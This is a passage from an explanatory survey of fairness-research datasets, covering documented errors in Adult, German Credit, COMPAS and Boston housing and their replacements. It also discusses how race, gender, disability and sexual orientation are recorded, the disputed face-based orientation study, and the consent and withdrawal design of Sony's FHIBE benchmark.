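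In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the Adult dataset to its source and rebuilt it with exact incomes for 49,531 people. In 1994, $50,000 was more than the income of 76% of Americans, 88% of Black Americans and 89% of women. A program that predicted an income below $50,000 for every woman would therefore be right about 89% of the time. A standard model trained on Adult was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Anyone judging by accuracy alone would conclude that the model served Black people and women best.

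Ding and colleagues then changed the income threshold. Equalising selection rates or true positive rates reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000, close to the median income, than at one near $50,000. A researcher who used only Adult could conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, when the loss would be large for a more typical outcome. Li and colleagues compared repairs on Adult, so the small losses of accuracy they found for several methods may also depend on this threshold.

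The data are noisy too. About 7% of the records have missing values, people tend to under-report their income in surveys, and the Census Bureau capped large capital gains at $99,999 so that nobody could identify the recipients.

### German Credit and the missing column for sex

German Credit comes from actual lending, but everyone in it received a loan. Because of these selective labels, it can't show whether the bank wrongly refused one group more often than another. It also contains a much higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, so the 30% of borrowers who broke their contracts doesn't reflect the bank's default rate, and positive predictive values calculated from the data don't apply to the bank's customers.

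The worst errors were in the documentation of sex and marital status. One code covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data. The original documentation listed a separate code for each combination. Because the groups share a code, nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from this column. Any experiment that compares men with women in German Credit has therefore put some people in the wrong group, and its results are not reliable evidence about sex discrimination.

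Researchers still make such comparisons. *FACROC* (Le Quy et al., 2025) and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) both report 310 women and 690 men. The UCI Machine Learning Repository still offers the old version of the data, so people can download it without seeing the correction.

The documentation also reversed the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of borrowers at a German bank appeared to be German. This error doesn't change the size of a measured gap between the two groups, but anyone explaining the gap would mistake each group for the other. Age doesn't have this problem, and Elzayn and Goldin used it to compare borrowers aged 25 to 60 with everyone else.

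### COMPAS and the extra reoffenders

ProPublica built the COMPAS dataset by matching risk scores to court, jail and prison records by name and date of birth, so some matches are wrong. It published the files so that others could check its work, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a larger error than these mismatches.

The reporters had arrest records up to the end of March 2016. To follow everyone for two years, they should have left out anyone scored after 1 April 2014. They did this for people with no new arrest but kept those who had one. Someone scored in October 2014 was therefore in the file only if police arrested them again. Removing the 998 reoffenders who should have been left out lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

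The error inflates the base rates and positive predictive values that ProPublica reported for Black and white defendants, because both depend on the proportion of reoffenders. It doesn't affect the false positive rates of 45% and 23%, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. False negative rates and overall accuracy change little. ProPublica's main finding about false positives therefore still holds, but a model trained on the file will overestimate reoffending.

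Even with corrected dates, the label records arrests instead of crimes, so it may pass on police bias. The inputs have a similar weakness. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests were a bad sign for a white man but suggested little about a Black man except that he had been living in the city.

The data have six racial categories. These include Hispanic, which US statistics usually treat as an ethnicity, but not Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. Bao and colleagues also cite research on other criminal-justice records in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had marked as Black.

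Some of the unfairness that researchers find in models trained on COMPAS may come from the researchers' own methods. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), averaging the predictions of many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, far less than many papers report. Each group's error rates varied widely from model to model, so a researcher who tests only a few models may be measuring chance variation. This finding applies to newly trained models and doesn't show that the score the courts used was fair.

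Bao and colleagues advise against using criminal-justice data as a general test of fairness methods. One of them had reviewed several papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome for a defendant, simply because it was labeled "positive" in the data. Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for researchers who only need to show how a method works.

### Missing traits, dropped groups and undocumented choices

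A sound dataset can still produce misleading results if researchers prepare it badly. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 papers, which used 36 datasets. They compared the protected attributes in the data with those listed in human-rights charters and in US and European discrimination law.

None of the 36 datasets recorded religion, although every charter and body of law that Simson and colleagues examined protects it. Three recorded disability or a health condition, but no experiment used that information. Simson and colleagues suggest several reasons for these gaps, including privacy law, the sensitivity of the data and the difficulty of representing many different disabilities in a few categories. When they checked papers from two 2023 conferences, they found a few experiments on disability and none on religion.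 A method of reducing discrimination that has worked for race and sex is therefore largely untested for disabled people and religious minorities.

Researchers also remove people whose attributes are recorded. Of 69 papers that used COMPAS, 59 gave enough detail to show how they had handled its six racial categories:

| Treatment of the racial categories | Papers |
|---|---|
| Kept all six | 1 |
| Dropped some groups | 38 |
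| Merged some groups | 20 |

Of these papers, 53 kept only two groups, most often Black and white defendants. Only the paper that used the full data kept Asian and Native American people as separate groups. Small groups produce imprecise estimates, but removing them hides that imprecision from the reader. A repair that equalises error rates for Black and white defendants could raise them for Native Americans, and most of these experiments would not detect it.

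Many papers don't explain such choices. Among 262 experiments that predicted an outcome, 41 lacked enough information to identify the outcome, and 23 lacked enough to identify the protected attribute. For half of the 262, readers could not be sure which inputs the researchers had used. Only 39% of all the experiments came with code.

A dataset's name is not enough to identify the records a study used. Adult has 48,842 people in Li and colleagues' study, 47,621 in *Where to Intervene?* (2026), 46,443 in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* and 45,222 after cleaning in *FACROC*. COMPAS has 6,172 people in Li and colleagues' study, 5,050 in *Where to Intervene?* and 4,020 in *FACROC*.

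To find out how much such differences matter, Simson and colleagues studied the Bank dataset, which records a Portuguese bank's calls to sell savings deposits and whether each customer bought one. Across nine papers, researchers had prepared the dataset in seven ways. They used two versions of the file, chose age, occupation or marital status as the protected attribute, and divided customers by age in three ways.

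The measured gap in selection rates depends on how a researcher groups ages. Suppose a classifier selects 60 of 100 people under 25, 640 of 800 people aged 25 to 59, and 40 of 100 people aged 60 or over. Comparing people under 25 with everyone else gives selection rates of 60% and 76%, a gap of 16 points. Comparing people aged 25 to 59 with everyone else gives rates of 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 points, even though the decisions are identical.

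Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven versions and ranked them, first by F1 score, a performance measure that combines positive predictive value and true positive rate. The rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They then ranked the models by how closely each met equalized odds, and the average correlation was only 0.04. In one run, the second-best model on one version was the second-worst on another. A company that chose the fairest model from a published comparison on Bank could easily have chosen a different one if the researchers had divided the ages differently.

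Rankings by selection rate were more stable, which Simson and colleagues attribute to the larger number of people who count towards each rate.

### Folktables and other replacements

Ding and colleagues created Folktables to reduce researchers' reliance on Adult. Its data come from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Recipients are legally required to respond. Researchers can predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, has stayed at the same address for a year, has a job, or travels more than 20 minutes to work. The national data for 2018 contain 620,937 to 3,236,107 people, depending on the task. Researchers can also choose a single state, any year from 2014 to 2018, or a different income threshold.

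Every task includes age, sex and race, and all except the income task include disability. The large number of records gives researchers less reason to drop small groups. However, none of the nine codes in the standard race column is Hispanic, and no task includes religion.

Variation that a single file could not show was visible in the new data. One repair reduced the racial gap in selection rates by about 10 percentage points in some states and hardly at all in others. Another, which equalised selection rates by changing thresholds, reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in some states and nearly 5 in others. A model adjusted to equalise selection rates in one state often had unequal rates in other states. The gaps varied much less from year to year than from state to state.

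The gap between the true positive rates for white and Black people was larger with more training data. It was 11.5 percentage points for a model trained on the rebuilt 1994 data and 14.8 points for one trained on about 1.6 million records from 2018.

Folktables also has limits. All its data come from the United States, and it records people's circumstances, not decisions an organisation made about them, so a good result on it can't establish that a repair will work for a lender. The income task keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold by default so that it can directly replace Adult. Some tasks are hard to learn from. A simple model was 73.7% accurate at predicting whether people had stayed at the same address, compared with 73.6% for giving everyone the same answer.

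A broader collection of datasets allows a stricter test of methods for reducing discrimination. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 datasets and tested seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. No method was consistently the best, and many changed a result by no more than 0.01. The effect of every method depended partly on how well the other inputs predicted the protected attribute, so an organisation could look for test datasets that resemble its own in this respect. However, nearly 60% of the datasets are American. The researchers also reduced each protected attribute to two groups for these tests because some of the methods can't handle more. The results therefore don't show how the methods treat smaller groups.

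### Whether researchers have moved on

Researchers adopted Folktables quickly but kept using the older datasets. Simson, Fabris and Kern checked fairness papers from two 2023 conferences and found that Adult appeared 13 times, Folktables 10 and COMPAS eight. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 uses of Adult, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS in the studies it reviews. In January 2026, Elzayn and Goldin's paper and *FairRF* both used these three datasets and Bank. *Where to Intervene?* (July 2026) uses the Folktables income task alongside Adult and COMPAS.

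Some recent papers also overlook the known faults. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes a group of datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, as needing no further cleaning for fairness research. Anyone who uses ProPublica's two-year COMPAS file without cleaning it will keep the 998 extra reoffenders.

Whether an old dataset is acceptable depends on the claim it is used to support. Elzayn and Goldin used theirs partly to confirm a mathematical identity, which holds for any data, so coding errors don't affect that result. A claim that one repair is better than another is much weaker if it relies on these datasets alone.

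### The Boston housing dataset

Programmers have gone further with one old dataset and removed it from a major software library. The Boston housing data came with scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, and many tutorials used them to teach people how to predict house prices. David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld had published the data in 1978 in a study of how much people would pay for cleaner air. The file gives the median home value in 506 areas around Boston and 13 other facts about each, including pollution, crime and the number of rooms. One of these, called B, comes from the Black share of the town's population, Bk:

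B = 1000(Bk − 0.63)²

| Black share of the town | B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 396.9 |
| 26% | 136.9 |
| 43% | 40 |
| 63% | 0 |
| 83% | 40 |
| 100% | 136.9 |

A B value of 396.9 can only mean that a town had no Black residents, and three of the first five rows have that value. Anyone can calculate the Black share of a town's population from B if that share is below 26%, but almost every higher share produces the same B as another share. For example, a B value of 40 could mean that the town was 43% or 83% Black.

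The formula encodes an assumption about racism in the housing market. Harrison and Rubinfeld expected that if white people regarded Black people as undesirable neighbours, home values would fall as the Black share rose from low to moderate levels. They expected market discrimination to make values higher again where the Black share was very high. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* points out that they gave no basis for putting the turning point at 63% and no evidence that the relationship had this shape. Other researchers found no support for the idea that segregation raised prices. A later analyst could not match every value of B to the original census figures.

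Harrison and Rubinfeld included B to separate the effect of pollution from other influences on prices. In a machine-learning exercise, a model trained on B learns to value homes partly by the race of the people living nearby. Deleting B may not be enough, because another column, the share of residents of "lower status" based on schooling and labouring jobs, could act as a proxy for race.

In *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset* (July 2017), Reina asked the scikit-learn developers to switch to housing data from Ames, Iowa, which had more than five times as many examples. He called the Boston variable based on the proportion of Black residents in each town racist, and thought a lesson on regression was the wrong place to study racism. Andreas Mueller, a scikit-learn developer, replied that too many tutorials depended on the Boston data. He also argued that without information on ethnicity,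 nobody could check whether automated decisions repeated past bias.

Others supported keeping it. Jacob Schreiber argued that a practice dataset with this fault would alert beginners to the problem before they worked on anything serious. Sean Violante said that researchers could not separate the effects of racism and pollution on prices without measuring racial make-up. Varoquaux (2017), another developer, wrote in the same discussion that all data about society reveal its inequalities and that "not working on such data is hiding problems, not fixing them". He also warned that replacements can be worse for teaching. When another project replaced a widely used test photograph of a woman called Lena with one of a raccoon, the new picture was less suitable for demonstrating some techniques.

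Juan Nunez-Iglesias, who had helped remove that photograph from a related library, saw merit on both sides of the moral question but thought the number of tutorials was a very weak reason to keep the data. The need to measure race is a stronger reason, but it supports keeping Adult more than Boston housing, because Adult gives each person's race in a separate column. Boston housing has only B, which doesn't let an auditor reliably pick out the mostly Black towns to check whether a model undervalues homes there. Boston housing could still teach beginners about bias if a teacher explained B, but a tutorial on regression might never do that.

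By October 2020 the developers had removed the data from scikit-learn's own examples and tests. Nunez-Iglesias (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, was by then inclined to keep the data for education, but wanted users to see a warning whenever they loaded them. In version 1.0, the developers began phasing out *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*. They warned users that the data had "an ethical problem" and strongly discouraged any use except studying such problems. They suggested housing data from California or Ames instead, and gave code for downloading the original file. They removed the function in version 1.2.

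The data are still publicly available. Fairlearn, a toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness, kept a copy for teaching, with a warning that appears by default, but scikit-learn no longer supplies the data to beginners who only want to practise regression.

### Questions to ask about a dataset

Before using, altering or retiring a dataset, researchers should ask whether the people in it consented and who chose the categories. They should also answer the following questions.

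| Stage | Question | What to do if the answer is unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Using | Does the label correspond to a decision that someone really makes? | Use the data to check that a method runs, not to predict its benefits |
| Using | Did a person's outcome affect whether they entered the data? | Correct the sample, or report only measures that the error doesn't change |
| Using | Does current documentation explain every code for the protected attribute? | Leave that attribute out of the analysis |
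| Using | Does the result hold at other thresholds, in other places and on other datasets? | Limit the claim to the conditions tested |
| Altering | Which groups will disappear if the researcher drops or merges categories? | Keep them separate with wide intervals, or list them as untested |
| Altering | Could someone else rebuild the same file and recover the original values? | Publish the version, the code and the untransformed columns |
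| Retiring | Would a correction or a warning solve the problem? | Publish the correction and link to it from every old copy |
| Retiring | Who uses the dataset, and does the replacement suit their purpose? | Announce the removal early and test the replacement first |
| Retiring | Will anyone need the data to check earlier findings? | Keep an archived copy, with the faults described where people download it |

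## Recording race, gender and other protected attributes for research

Researchers can't measure discrimination between groups without knowing who belongs to each one. But a file that records people's race, gender or disability can expose them to harm, make disputed categories look like settled facts, and give a company the examples it needs to train software that guesses these traits. Researchers have to weigh these risks before they collect anything, because they can't recall a file once others have copied it.

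### The case for recording and the case against

The main argument for recording protected attributes is that a disparity nobody measures continues to harm people. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe the options of a developer who wants to test an image model for bias. Detailed public datasets often carry legal or ethical risks, and the few whose subjects consented are limited. Outsiders can't examine private datasets, and some datasets that their creators withdrew still circulate in altered copies. Some developers don't test at all, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*. Sony built a dataset to fill this gap, so it has an interest in stressing the problem. But the researchers who measured the racial gap in US tax audits also lacked suitable data, and had to infer taxpayers' race.

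Auditors can sometimes find a fault without data on protected attributes. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of predictive policing in 13 US jurisdictions. In nine, the systems used data from periods when the jurisdiction was under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. An auditor can object to such data without knowing any individual's race, but would need that information to measure how much more often the police stopped one group, or whether a new model had reduced the gap.

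The case against recording protected attributes is that it could harm the people the audit is meant to protect if the data leak or a government demands them. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, counts at least eight countries that punish homosexuality with death. Measuring people can also help turn a label into a legal category. In 1937, zoologists at Stellenbosch University measured the bodies of 133 men they classed as "coloured". According to the account Leuner cites, this work ultimately led South Africa to recognise a separate racial group, to which it could then apply apartheid laws.

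Whether these dangers rule out recording a trait depends on the trait and the country. Recording applicants' ages for a loan audit in Britain is easy to defend. A lender that records race can limit the exposure by keeping the answers away from the staff who decide on loans. But no access rule gives enough protection when a leak could get someone killed, as it could if a lender recorded sexual orientation in a country that executes gay people.

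### What a racial category measures

Two records of a person's race can differ and both be correct, because they can describe different aspects of race. The table follows a scheme that Hanna and colleagues adapted from Roth.

| How the record was made | What it captures | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The person answers an open question | Identity in the person's own words | Voting, social networks, choice of neighbourhood |
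| The person ticks a box | Identity within fixed options | Population change, rates of disease |
| An observer judges at first sight | The race strangers see | Racial profiling, discrimination in public |
| An observer judges after talking to the person | The race people infer from accent, surname and so on | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| The person says what race others assume | The race the person expects others to see | Perceived discrimination |
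| Someone uses a physical scale, such as skin tone | Appearance | Discrimination based on looks, errors in image software |

The race recorded in a police file may be the person's own answer, an entry copied from another state record or an officer's judgement, and it can change from one file to the next. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of ProPublica's reporters how Broward County had classified the defendants in the COMPAS data, he didn't know. The best-known gap in the field, between Black and white defendants, is therefore based on racial classifications whose source is unknown.

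An audit's result can depend on whether people's groups are recorded from their own descriptions or from an observer's impressions. Suppose 100 people describe themselves as belonging to group B, but strangers take 30 of them for members of group A. Another 100 describe themselves as A, and strangers agree. A letting agent refuses half of the people he takes for B and a fifth of everyone else. An auditor who goes by first impressions will measure refusal rates of 50% and 20%, a gap of 30 percentage points. An auditor who asks people to describe themselves will count 41 refusals (35 + 6) among the 100 people in group B and 20 among the 100 in group A, a gap of 21 points. The 30-point gap is the better measure of how the agent behaves.

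A decision can also change how people later report their race. Research that Hanna and colleagues cite found that people who lose a job or go to prison may later identify with a darker racial group, and people whose position improves may identify with a lighter one. Asking people their race before the decision avoids this problem.

Governments also change how they record race. In the United States, census interviewers judged people's race until the 1960 census, which asked people to identify themselves. A 1977 federal standard set five groups, and its 1997 revision let people give more than one race, separated Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders from Asians, and treated Hispanic as an ethnicity instead of a race. Such changes can alter a group's recorded size even if the population stays the same. Governments can also stop collecting data. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission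 has proposed ending the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their staff, which would remove a source that auditors can now compare with an employer's own figures.

### Race as a fixed attribute

Hanna and colleagues argue that states and scientists created racial categories at particular times and for particular purposes, often to rank people or decide who could be a citizen. Race therefore describes how people and institutions treat one another, rather than an individual trait like height. Fairness researchers usually ignore this and store race as a column with a few interchangeable values. A researcher who equalises a rate between two groups may never ask what made them unequal, and may attribute the effects of racism to race.

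Hanna and colleagues want to keep racial categories. Benthall and Haynes had proposed replacing them with groups that an algorithm would find from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues reply that race still governs how people are treated, that segregation matters less in some settings than others, and that readers would interpret the new groups as races anyway. They advise researchers to explain their choice of categories, state who assigned them, and collect more than one measure where possible.

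A measured gap is real whatever race is, and a lender that approves 56% of one group and 75% of another has to account for the difference. The argument about what race is matters more for deciding who belongs to each group and for explaining the gap. Recording several measures of race reveals more about each person in the file, so it suits a small study better than a bank's full customer list.

### How consistently face datasets label race

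Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether the same racial categories have the same meaning in different datasets. They chose four face datasets used in fairness research (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW), which each contain between 9,906 and 71,781 photographs and use the categories Black, white, Asian and South Asian. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on 80% of the photographs to predict the racial label, so that it would learn whatever rules the annotators had followed. They then ran all the classifiers on the same faces.

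The classifiers matched the labels in the unused part of their own dataset 81% to 93% of the time, but those in the other datasets only 72% to 81% of the time on average. The table shows how closely the four classifiers agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For the last column, Khan and Fu collected 27 to 49 photographs of people from each of eight ethnic groups.

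| Category | Agreement on faces with this label | Agreement on two ethnic groups from the region |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | Gambian 0.89, Ethiopian 0.58 |
| Asian | 0.73 | Korean 0.96, Filipino 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.65 | Bengali 0.70, Balochi 0.35 |
| White | 0.62 | Icelandic 0.94, Sardinian 0.49 |

Khan and Fu suspect that the classifiers agreed so often about Black faces because all four datasets share a narrow stereotype, since the classifiers disagreed much more about Ethiopians. Although the samples of ethnic groups are small, the differences are large.

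The classifiers could also disagree because each dataset contains too few kinds of face. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three, trained a classifier on each part, and measured how well those three agreed on faces from the other datasets. On average, the three agreed slightly more than the four original classifiers did (0.72 against 0.67 on BFW's faces, for example), although each had learned from far fewer photographs. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. That is plausible, but classifiers trained on pictures from one source may also share its other peculiarities, and so agree for reasons unrelated to race.

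A developer who reduces errors on "white" or "South Asian" faces in one dataset therefore can't assume the improvement will appear in another. The experiment also confirms one of the fears about recording race, because each of these datasets, which researchers use to test for unfairness, was enough to train a program that guesses people's race from their faces.

### Gender, disability and sexual orientation

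Many datasets allow only two genders, sometimes against the wishes of the people who build them. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. Two of them said that the two gender labels usually used in medical data leave out many people, but curators felt that practical constraints forced them to use categories they considered inadequate. *Gender Shades* also used only two genders, although it replaced race with skin type.

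In a survey of 8,000 Americans by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, about 2% identified with both or neither of the pronouns "she" and "he" (*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*). At that rate, if the invented lender recorded gender with only two labels, it would misdescribe about 40 of its 2,000 applicants and could not check whether it refused them more often.

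Guessing gender from appearance causes further errors. When Xiang and colleagues had CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, choose gender labels for photographs, it often mislabelled people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". If researchers label gender this way, their comparisons between genders will partly be comparisons between hairstyles. Asking for pronouns avoids the guess, and many people already share theirs publicly. But transgender women and other women may all use "she", so researchers can't tell from pronouns alone whether a system treats transgender women worse than other women.

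Disability is harder to record safely. Xiang and colleagues let participants choose whether to disclose a disability, and published only totals. Withholding the individual answers protects the participants, but it prevents outside researchers from using the dataset to test whether software works less well for disabled people.

For sexual orientation, even the size of the group depends on whether a survey asks about identity or attraction. In the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, about 6% of respondents called themselves homosexual, gay or lesbian, while 10% of the men and 20% of the women reported some attraction to their own sex.

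### The study that inferred sexual orientation from faces

In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski announced that a computer could tell gay people from straight people by their faces. They collected 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public profiles on a dating website, about half of them of people seeking a partner of the same sex. Existing face-recognition software turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simpler model learned which numbers went with which group. They then gave the model pairs of people, one gay and one straight, and counted how often it correctly told which was which, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

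| Basis for the guess | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| A human judge, one photograph | 61% | 54% |
| The model, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| The model, five photographs | 91% | 83% |

Wang and Kosinski also reported that gay men's faces were slightly more feminine on average and lesbians' slightly more masculine, and linked this to hormones before birth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offered a simpler explanation based on grooming and habits. Using survey answers to seven yes-or-no questions about things such as eyeshadow, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, they could identify the lesbian in a pair of women 70% of the time, compared with 71% for Wang and Kosinski's model using a whole photograph. They also suggested that straight men tend to hold the camera lower, which makes the chin look larger.

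Leuner repeated the experiment with 20,910 new photographs from dating websites and reached an accuracy of 68% for men and 77% for women. A model given only heavily blurred pictures still reached 63% and 72%, so colour and brightness carried much of the information. But Leuner found no link between orientation and head angle, and the models' predictions didn't change when a few people changed their glasses, make-up or facial hair. Dating photographs contain information about orientation, but nobody has established how much of it comes from face shape.

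A high score on matched pairs is also weak evidence that a classifier can identify gay people in the general population. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, imagine a classifier that correctly labels 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, in a population that is 4% gay. Among 10,000 people, it would flag as gay 360 of the 400 who are gay and 960 of the 9,600 who are straight, so almost three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

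Kosinski and Wang (2022) reply in *Author Note* that someone could flag only the men with the highest scores. In their example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, 47 of the 100 highest-scoring men are gay, as are nine of the top ten. Both calculations are sound. A government prepared to persecute people on a hunch might not care about its mistakes, and the straight men it flagged would suffer too.

There are also doubts about the data. Gelman (2024), in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, shared an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski posted. Wang and Kosinski's paper reports 3,947 gay men after they balanced their sample. The critics shuffled the data five million times, rebalanced it each time, and never got fewer than 3,994. In a later version of the files, shuffling the data lowered the model's success rate to below 57%. Gelman had not checked the reanalysis, and the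 posted files differ from the originals because the researchers removed some variables and added noise to protect people. Leuner's result doesn't depend on those files.

Kosinski and Wang say they published the study as a warning. They argue that companies and governments already used such software and that gay people deserved to know what it could reveal. They add that the threat to privacy is the same whether the model relies on grooming or bone structure. They are right about that, so the warning didn't need the theory about hormones, which can't be tested with photographs that people chose and posed for. But the study is a weaker warning than it looks, because the gay people in it had disclosed their orientation, either in a dating profile or, in a smaller test on men's pictures, on Facebook. People who hide their orientation are in the most danger, and the study didn't test whether the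 model would recognise them.

The people in the dating photographs had disclosed their sexual orientation to find a partner, and the researchers used that disclosure to train a model that predicts it. The code file released with the data includes a request that nobody use the data for new research, but this doesn't prevent anyone from doing so.

### Purpose, consent and withdrawal

More careful researchers start by deciding what their data are for. Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in November 2025, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. It is meant for testing whether software that detects faces, recognises people or answers questions about pictures works equally well for everyone. Its terms, set out in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), forbid training any model on it, except to detect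 or reduce bias, and forbid inferring traits such as race or religion.

FHIBE's terms also rule out testing tools that categorise people by their bodies or that serve law enforcement. They would have prevented a study like Wang and Kosinski's, but they would also stop an auditor from using FHIBE to test the gender classifiers in *Gender Shades* or the face-search software of the British police, where errors can do serious harm.

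Everyone pictured had to sign a consent form. Sony required recruiters to tell them that the company would publish their pictures and personal details, and that strangers might misuse these, for instance in deepfakes. They also had to pass a short English test, because all the documents were in English. Sony told the recruiting companies not to pay people for bringing in friends, because the friends might feel pressured to agree. It discarded 5,855 of the 28,703 pictures it received because of problems with consent or copyright forms.

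Participants in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony promises to act within 30 days, publish a new version without their pictures and email every user asking them to delete the old one. Sony can't make users delete their copies, or undo research or software that already relies on the pictures. Because the dataset's contents may change, anyone who reports a result from it should state which version they used.

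### Payment and self-description

Sony required that the people pictured be paid at least the local minimum wage, and the typical person received 12 times that. Other curators often can't check what people are paid. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that the recruiting company treated exact pay rates as confidential.

Good pay also attracted fraud. Some people apparently submitted strangers' pictures from the internet, and higher pay for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, may have encouraged them. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious pictures. They then searched by hand for 400 of the 2,017 people who were left, found 14 online and removed their pictures too. At that rate, pictures of several dozen of the people they didn't search for may also be online. Some of those people may have posted the pictures themselves, but others may be in the dataset without having agreed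 to it.

Participants chose their own pronouns from six categories and their ancestry from 20 regions, and could select more than one ancestry. Xiang and colleagues preferred ancestry to race because racial categories differ between countries. But an American auditor who has to report results by race can't reliably convert ancestry into race. The dataset also records skin tone, which doesn't replace ancestry. Gaps between groups defined by both were much larger than gaps between groups defined by only one, although some of that difference may be chance, because finer groups contain fewer people.

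### Re-identification, access and documentation

Removing names does little to hide someone whose face is visible. Recorded attributes can also help identify people, even without the pictures. Age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together divide Sony's FHIBE image dataset into 1,234 groups, half of which have nine pictures or fewer and some only one. Sony replaced exact locations with the city and country, and painted over bystanders, number plates and documents. It withheld individual answers about disability, pregnancy, height, weight, country of residence and family relationships. Hutiri and Hoag still warn that nobody can guarantee anonymity, and that in some places a person's pronouns alone could lead to discrimination.

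Anyone can download FHIBE for free after registering and accepting the terms. Sony keeps a list of users so that it can tell them about withdrawals, but doesn't monitor what they do with the data. Curators told Zhao and colleagues that they usually can't trace who uses their data, because a citation may refer only to the ideas in a paper. For traits that are more dangerous to expose, it is safer to keep the data on one secure computer and let approved researchers send in their code. In the EU, the organisation would also need a legal exception, such as Article 4a, to hold special-category data.

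Good documentation lists the groups that a dataset leaves out or under-represents. About 45% of FHIBE's pictures come from Africa and 4% from Europe, and older people are under-represented. Residents of mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. The pictures are also easier than most, because people usually stand near the centre and close to the camera. This probably helps explain why many models did better on FHIBE than on pictures collected from the web, and it makes a good result on FHIBE weaker evidence than a bad one.

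Detailed records can also explain why a model performs better for one group than another. In one test, models that find people in pictures performed better for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on another dataset, FACET. For one of the models, the difference on FHIBE disappeared among pictures in which most of the body was visible, so pose and obstructions probably caused much of it. In face recognition, Xiang and colleagues traced lower accuracy for people who use "she" to their more varied hairstyles. A developer could act on that finding without collecting more pictures of women.

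The pictures cost about $308,500, and checking, legal work and the website cost another $450,000. The total is about $74 for each published picture, excluding pay for the 25 staff who worked on the project at various times over two to three years. GeoDE, a dataset of 61,940 pictures without people, cost $1.08 a picture. Honouring withdrawals also costs money for as long as the dataset is available. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that no university or company wants to pay for maintenance year after year. A research group that copies Sony's design should therefore secure that money before it promises anyone the right to withdraw.
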